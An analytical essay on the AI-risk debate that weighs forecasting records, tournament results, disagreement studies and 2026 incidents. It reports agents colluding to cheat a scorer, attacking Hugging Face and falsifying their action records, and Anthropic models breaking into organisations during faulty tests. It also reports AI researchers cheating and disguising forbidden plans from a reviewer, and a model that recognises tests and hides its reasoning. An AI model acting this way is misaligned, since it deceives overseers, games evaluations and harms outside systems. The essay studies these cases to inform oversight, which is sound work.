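As a young man, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, would probably destroy humanity by 2010. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel treats this prediction as evidence of a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and thinks it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current claims about AI. When a defender compared the old prediction to a dumb high school essay, Garfinkel replied that people don't usually found an organisation and spend years of their lives because of a high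 school essay.

Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's mistakes isn't a fair sample, and he called the examples "cherry-picked" in the post. He later explained that he had used the first ones that came to mind, and that he had decided to publish because he disliked a post in which Yudkowsky treated everyone's death as virtually certain. One commenter answered that most thinkers with cleaner records have never risked a big claim. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky may well be overconfident, but thought pioneers are useful mainly for showing which ideas to take seriously. That is a good reason to read Yudkowsky but not to accept MIRI's 90 percent, because the first person to take an idea seriously may not be the best judge of how likely it is.

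Yudkowsky has also had successes. By early 2022 he and Christiano had publicly compared forecasts of whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16 percent chance and Christiano about 8 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so a reader who had trusted both men equally should then have favoured Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. But unlike the nanotechnology forecast, this one was about how capable AI would become, not whether a new technology would kill everyone.

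Accelerationists have fewer failed predictions on record, partly because they have made fewer that anyone can check. Verdon refuses to give probabilities, and most of Andreessen's claims about AI have no dates. Kurzweil's law did imply a figure for US growth, but actual growth fell short of it.

Sceptics who expected AI progress to plateau have so far predicted badly. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In November 2026 Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, it is hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim, though he also complained about reliability, which is still a problem. A plateau could still come. In *Despite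 the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress no longer looks exponential after adjusting for rising investment, which could stop rising if investors lost confidence.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute checked how much probability the participants had given to the progress that AI actually made:

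| What AI did well at | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (gold standard) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities each group gave them would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the fair ratio is much smaller.

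The experts also expected more from other technologies, and there they were wrong. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress everywhere. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a rule that simply assumed nothing would change. (Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which helped the rule.)

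These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for trusting superforecasters over experts, at least about how fast AI will improve. They don't show whose estimate of extinction risk is better. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was. This isn't very surprising, since many of the questions weren't about AI, and someone can expect rapid AI progress without expecting danger, as Prakash Narayanan does.

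More forecasts can be checked in 2030. One concerns whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever human minds can) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### The breach of Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of the July 2026 breach. Wijk and Cotra were working for METR and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them records of the agents' actions and reasoning but didn't pay them.

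OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a test of hacking skill that each was supposed to take alone. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they found a way to cheat on any task in the test within four hours. But they mistakenly believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obviously obtained by cheating, so they tried to fool it. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

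Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents acting separately to steal answers. Instead, she reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she found large teams in which some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 percent of the records contained faked actions, though the ones the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice.

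This is good evidence for MIRI's claim that training a system to score well can make it pursue results its developers never wanted and work around obstacles to get them. One commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. That may be right, but it isn't very reassuring, because MIRI's argument only requires AI to have goals in that sense.

The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted power or would have hurt anyone to get it. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. MIRI and its critics disagree mostly about whether AI would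 have those two traits. The agents behaved more like students cheating in an exam than like aliens, which fits Collier's view that AI picks up familiar human motives.

Cotra nevertheless feels that the incident was more than halfway from earlier cheating by AI to a full takeover. Nobody knows how far apart those two points are, so her estimate expresses how alarmed she is. She reasons that the agents could easily have tried to fool human investigators if they had happened to care about that instead of the scorer. Christiano similarly asks what would happen if the same failure occurred in the AI systems of 2028, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026).

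The investigators looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and plans for preventing another attack. They therefore couldn't determine why the agents behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR still wants to know, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. If one badly designed training run caused the behaviour, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it an engineering fault. If the behaviour keeps returning under different training, MIRI's explanation becomes much more likely.

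### Incidents at other laboratories

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. This makes it harder to blame such incidents on one careless company. But when a faulty test gives a model access to real systems, the model may attack them because it was told to attack something. The disclosure is therefore better evidence that laboratories make dangerous mistakes than that their models have bad goals.

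Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counts three major escapes from closed test environments by early September, and argues that calling the agents "rogue" treats them like people and obscures other issues. The criticism is fair if the word makes readers forget who built the agents and who was supposed to secure the test. But companies still have to stop a system from breaking into computers, whatever they call it.

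These incidents also suggest that limiting what AI systems can access, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, is harder than it sounds, because the companies that failed to do it employ some of the world's best security engineers.

### AI that works on alignment

Some of the year's evidence was more encouraging. MIRI thinks an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust with the job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether today's AI can do a simpler part of that job. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run AI "researchers" that tried to correct ten faults in smaller models, including agreeing with users' mistakes, lying under pressure and seeking power. Two of the three have positions at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

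For each fault, five AI researchers read earlier studies, proposed ways of training the model, tried each for about half an hour and shared their results. Each method's score was the geometric mean, across several tests, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect behaviour. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests would score 40 percent, compared with 57 percent using an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero. This made it hard to score well by improving on only one kind of question.

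For all ten faults, the best method also worked on a test the AI researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven faults the humans worked on, the AI researchers beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AI researchers, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The improvements were also partial. In two runs on the fault of agreeing with users' mistakes, the complete system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

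In a separate trial, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8. The early version then scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. MacAskill's plan for aligning AI in stages depends on steps like this, but the trial covered only one step, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

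The results make it less plausible that AI will only sabotage alignment research or lead it nowhere. But people could design tests for all ten faults in advance, so the AI's task was like the crossword, whose answers are easy to check. Alignment may depend more on problems like the doctor's advice, which is hard to check. Chen and colleagues point out that if nobody knows about a fault, the AI researchers have no test to improve on.

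They also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, the AI researchers resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The reviewer of suspicious cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it might miss dishonesty that it shared with the AI researchers.

### Growth and interest rates

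Evidence for the rapid growth that some accelerationists expect is much weaker. AI seems to have roughly doubled the pace of development inside Anthropic, by METR's estimate, but US growth figures up to 2024 show no comparable acceleration. This fits Jones's argument about weak links and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion. The lack of acceleration isn't evidence that AI is safe, because attacks don't depend on AI spreading through the economy.

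Market prices are evidence of what investors expect. Cowen asks people who predict disaster why they don't short the market (bet that prices will fall), a challenge Shapira discusses in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Not shorting the market is poor evidence that doomers are insincere, because nobody could collect the winnings after extinction, and AI might make companies very profitable first.

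Interest rates are a better test, and Shapira concedes that Cowen has a point there. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers should have to pay them more. In a simple model with log utility:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience at 1 percent, growth at 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If people expected growth of 10 percent, it would be 11 percent. If they expected ordinary growth and a 10 percent yearly risk of extinction, it would be 13 percent. In 2025 the real rate on long-term US government bonds was about 2 percent, so investors as a whole seemed to expect neither explosive growth nor disaster. That is some evidence against both camps, but it is only as strong as investors' understanding of AI. Investors may have underestimated AI, as the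 superforecasters did.

### Who changed their mind

Christiano has become much more worried since 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. In November 2026 he saw a high risk of one within three years, and something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast as they could (Christiano and Wiblin). El Diario de Sonora reported the coin flip without that condition, which makes his forecast sound more pessimistic than it was. He also says that there is no reference class for a takeover and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. He admits that he, too, would once have called the July incident wild science fiction.

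Mowshowitz describes others who have moved in the same direction in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because he thought AI was advancing too fast and his team was designing chips to speed it up. Yudkowsky and Soares's book convinced Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman. Myle reports in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings* that Hinton no longer believes AI smarter than humans is at least a decade away. On the left, where critics had often dismissed talk of extinction as a distraction, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

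In one poll that Mowshowitz quotes, 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but they ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. He suspects that opinion has shifted less than it seems.

Shapira notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry. The withdrawal doesn't show that his views on AI changed, since he may have changed his mind only about the fund.

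Other people haven't changed their minds. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Ben Goertzel still calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "extremely incorrect". He has worked on human-level AI for decades, so he knows the arguments well, but he also has a career invested in the opposite conclusion. wolajacy accepts that AI carries a moderate risk of extinction but thinks never building superintelligence would be worse, and fears that a pause would end the investment needed to build it. An incident like July's could refute that position only if it showed that the risk is well above moderate.

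### Whether any result could count against them

Critics accuse doomers of treating bad behaviour by AI as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Doomers do have some reason to discount good behaviour. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning when it recognised that someone was reading it.

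But discounting good behaviour is different from counting it as evidence of danger. Suppose a dangerous AI would fail a certain test 10 percent of the time, because it usually recognises the test, and a safe AI would fail 1 percent of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the AI is dangerous by 10, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is safe by only 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. Anyone who accepts these figures can react strongly to failures and weakly to passes, but must still count each pass as some evidence of safety. Twenty independent passes would multiply the odds of safety by 1.1^20, or nearly 7. The combined effect would be much smaller if the AI recognised all twenty tests for the same reason.

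If a dangerous AI would never fail a test, passing would not be evidence of safety, but failing would show that the AI was not dangerous in that way. Nobody can consistently treat both July's cheating and a year without cheating as confirmation. Yudkowsky himself made this argument in 2007, using the example of Earl Warren, California's attorney general, who in 1942 called the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans an ominous sign. He argued that if sabotage would have been evidence of a conspiracy, its absence had to be at least weak evidence against one.

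Accelerationists can protect their beliefs in a similar way. If AI causes no harm, they can say it is safe, and if it does, they can say the harm was a bug that companies will learn from. They can blame slow growth on regulation. Each explanation might be true in a particular case, but someone who always has one ready isn't learning from events. Verdon's claim that customers will reject unreliable AI is more useful because evidence could show it is wrong. The evidence so far is mixed. Rodriguez says OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security, but also that OpenAI released Astra after the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

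Sceptics can also make predictions that are hard to disprove. Arvind Narayanan now says that AI will remain a normal technology unless there is a discontinuity, so he could call any abrupt change a discontinuity afterwards. He could avoid this by saying in advance what would count as one.

### What should move each side

Waiting to see whether AI takes over is a slow way to test forecasts of that risk. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports a forecast by Christiano that people can check at the end of 2027. If he forecast a 10 percent risk every year for ten years, he would have given a 35 percent probability (0.9^10) to no takeover in that time. A sceptic who forecast 0.1 percent each year would have given that outcome 99 percent. Ten years without a takeover would therefore favour the sceptic by less than 3 to 1, so it makes more sense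 to look for smaller events about which the two sides make different predictions.

Doomers should become less worried if safety researchers can reliably find hidden goals in AI models. To test this, one group could secretly train bad goals into some models, and a second group could try to identify them, even when the models can recognise tests. If the second group kept succeeding as models became more capable, MIRI would have to give up much of its claim that nobody can see what goals an AI has. Fixes for cheating that carry over to new situations should also count against MIRI. Christiano and Wiblin report that, at present, models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

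The evidence against MIRI would be even stronger if AI researchers could find and fix faults that nobody had designed a test for. Christiano hopes that AI will work out how to control superintelligence. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of succeeding.

People who think the danger is negligible should change their minds if investigators find agents that hid from *people* for months, copied themselves somewhere their developers couldn't reach, or recruited newer models to help them. In August 2026, Cotra expected that agents would probably be able to maintain such a secret presence inside an AI company within six months. Her forecast is hard to check because agents that succeeded would leave no obvious trace. Companies could give outside investigators regular access to their records and computers, so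 that finding nothing would be real evidence that no agents were hiding there.

Accelerationists who rely on markets should reconsider if companies that have serious incidents keep gaining customers without fixing the causes. Those who promise explosive growth should lower their forecasts if AI takes over most research and economic growth in rich countries is still near 2 percent ten years later. Growth above 5 percent for several years would count equally against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it would be little evidence of whether people could control the AI systems that produced it.

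## Why informed people still disagree

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't disagree about the probability of a claim, including one about AI, if they start with the same probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of what each now believes. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical starting probabilities problematic.

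People who start far apart can stay apart even if both respond perfectly to evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a worried person puts it at 25 percent. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should now say about 1 percent and the worried person about 77 percent, so the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

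### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together real people whose opinions were about that far apart. Some readers of the results of its 2022 tournament had suspected that the superforecasters didn't understand the arguments for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped choose the worried group. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on an online forum and held calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

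Neither group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 changed much. The sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously, not because the sceptics had persuaded them.

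The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as a catastrophe. Carlsmith would also count an AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless. The definition doesn't explain most of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the worried group's median was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent.

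Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either, since each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed one exception. The sceptics' first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong, but their summary of the worried side left out that group's first argument, that *survival* requires many things to go right. Each side broke the other's predicted outcome into steps, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes either outcome look unlikely.

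Participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions that would have answers by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Even this question would do little to narrow the gap between one typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. They began 22.7 points apart. If the answer is yes, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent while Blake stayed near 0.2, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it is no, Yael would come down to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to about 19. Their combined forecast puts the chance of a yes at 22 percent, so the average gap afterwards would be 0.22 × 30 + 0.78 × 19, or between 21 and 22 points, which is about one point smaller than at the start.

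Part of the reason is arithmetical. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can therefore give at most a 10 percent chance to later putting it at 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already contributes 0.1 percent to the average. So no single question is likely to change a strong sceptic's mind by much.

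The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The researchers asked when AI might cause extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. These were the median answers:

| Period | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

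(Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.)

Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and businesses would adopt new machines slowly. They generally started from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast change will come and which past cases to compare AI with.

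An accelerationist could be right about economic growth without settling the argument about safety. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070 was 43 percent, compared with 2 percent for the sceptics. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

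People are stubborn in disputes about other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after working with their opponents in such disputes. About 34 percent said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can also agree about what to do. One sceptic in the institute's study thought the same policies were needed whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent, because both were far too high.

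### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Unfamiliarity might matter more among AI researchers who haven't spent 80 hours on the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. He asked how well they knew terms from safety research, such as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would want some of the same things, like staying switched on. About 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

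Those who knew the terms tended to worry more. Another term, *scalable oversight*, means ways for people to supervise AI more capable than they are. Of the participants familiar with it, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they reject it.

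Field's evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion (0.23²). Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and safety researchers, 9 percent of the sample, use it at work. Field also had some participants read a warning by Stuart Russell and others a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, but no text clearly changed their opinions. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, so people interested in AI safety may be overrepresented.

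Sceptics may also not read about superintelligence because they think existing methods are a dead end, which leaves them little reason to study how to supervise the AI those methods produce. Only 27 percent of Field's participants thought existing methods could produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists, and safety researchers were much more likely than academics to think so. The worried participants, in turn, knew slightly less about the technical side of machine learning.

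### Which premises people dispute

The two sides may disagree simply because they want different things. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) looked for evidence of this in interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast. Its 2026 revision covers 493 episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. The researchers used AI models to break each guest's arguments about AI into premises, then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, giving 9,182 pairs about existential risk. Where two conclusions conflicted, they used the models to look for the *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

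| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The small remainder concerned definitions. The two columns would match if speakers disagreed equally often about every type of premise. They disagreed more often than that about causes and forecasts, and less often about present facts and values.

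One pair is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could contain a bad one, and whether past success in fixing dangerous technologies is relevant to a failure that nobody survives.

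The method can detect conflicts over values. In arguments about AI companions, for example, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, although that sample was small. Two human reviewers also checked 200 of the arguments that the models had extracted, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. (Finding the root of a disagreement takes more judgement than finding the arguments.)

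Truong and colleagues studied opinions about whether AI is dangerous, but values matter more when people decide what to do about it. Two people who agree on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction can still disagree about whether to delay, because one counts future generations and the other only people alive now.

### What a bad motive can show

None of this explains why one person trusts a theoretical argument and another trusts precedent. Each side often attributes the other's beliefs to friends, hopes or money. These explanations may be true, but they can show less than people think.

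Suppose you believe there is a 10 percent chance that a bridge is unsafe, and an engineer tells you it is unsafe. If she is four times as likely to say this about an unsafe bridge as about a safe one, your estimate should rise to about 31 percent. Then you learn that a rival builder paid her to say it regardless of what she found. Her opinion is now worthless as evidence, so your estimate should return to 10 percent. It shouldn't fall to zero, because the payment has no bearing on whether the bridge is safe.

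Evidence that people formed a belief badly is a reason to stop counting their opinion in its favour, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. If they also offered separate evidence for the belief, you would still need to examine it.

### Who joins which group

People's opinions about AI affect which jobs they take. Imagine that 1,000 computer scientists hear the case for AI danger, and the 50 who find it convincing become safety researchers. Almost all safety researchers would then agree that AI is dangerous, even though the argument convinced only 5 percent of those who heard it. AI companies probably attract more people who doubt the danger, because few people apply to build a technology they expect to kill everyone, though some join in the hope of making it safer.

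Superforecasters are a selected group too, having earned the title on short-range questions, where assuming that little will change often works well. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics in its study were better at meeting deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. The institute hasn't tested whether personality affects forecasts.

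Selection of this kind happens in every field. People who find earthquakes frightening may be more likely to become seismologists, and earthquakes are still dangerous. But selection does undermine arguments based on how many experts hold a view. It would be more informative to see what people conclude when they study the subject carefully without having chosen it. The institute's sceptics come closest to this, and a commenter beneath its summary took their failure to change their minds as a strong sign that the arguments for high risk aren't good enough. That is a fair point against anyone who finds the case for high risk obvious. But the organisers had picked those forecasters because they already put the risk below 1 percent, so they weren't a neutral group either.

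### p(doom) as a badge

Stating a p(doom) can also show which group someone belongs to. A figure of 30 percent sounds responsible in some circles, where 0.1 percent would sound naive, but hysterical in others. People who want their circle's respect will feel some pressure to give its usual answer. Hinton openly lowered his public figure because of what others thought, though he did so because he respected their judgement.

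Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both the worried group and the sceptics, learning that their own peers had changed their minds would be among the most informative things that could happen. They asked participants to imagine that by 2030 at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, had halved their estimates of the risk. This would have greatly reassured the worried group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference. (Christiano has since become more worried.)

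The researchers think this probably has less to do with fitting in than with information, since a change of mind by someone whose reasoning you trust suggests that she has learned something. Treating experts this way is sensible, because nobody can check every argument, but it makes agreement within a group weaker evidence than it looks. Loyalty doesn't completely determine people's estimates, though, since six of the 11 worried participants lowered theirs.

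### The resemblance to religion

Predictions that AI will soon either destroy humanity or make it immortal resemble religious beliefs about the end of the world. In both, a higher power is coming, most people are ignoring the signs, and a small group that understands them may decide whether everyone is saved. The same commenter on the institute's study noted that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, which is a flattering belief. A superforecaster would lose very little by admitting that the risk was 2 percent. The religious comparison can also be applied to accelerationists, since Verdon writes of the "will of the universe" and some of his allies look forward to endless abundance. In their TESCREAL thesis, Gebru and Torres trace both camps to related ideologies.

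People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, which is a reason to start with a low probability when somebody predicts it again. But this record is a little less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be here to examine it if a prediction of extinction had come true. Most of the past predictions also rested on revelation, which outsiders couldn't test, while MIRI's argument includes claims about how training works that researchers can test.

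The rest of the comparison concerns how the belief feels to those who hold it, which is weak evidence of whether it is true. Fear of nuclear war also involved sudden fire from the sky and warnings from a few scientists, yet it was a response to real missiles.

### Money

Both sides have put money into American politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among its largest donors. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger rules for AI.

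Andreessen's firm and Anthropic could both profit from the policies they support. Safety charities depend on donors who are afraid of AI, and some sceptics make a living by arguing in books and newsletters that the fear is nonsense. Almost everyone who speaks about AI professionally has a similar stake, so having one doesn't show who is wrong. Their beliefs may also have come first, because people tend to invest in, work for and give to things they already believe in.

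Knowing what someone stands to gain can help in deciding how much to trust them. An AI executive would probably say his product was safe whether or not it was. O'Callahan had no obvious financial reason to resign from Google over the pace of AI, and the institute's superforecasters had none to stay sceptical, since it paid them by the hour whatever they concluded. Both deserve more trust than a campaign advertisement, but they can't both be right about how much danger there is.
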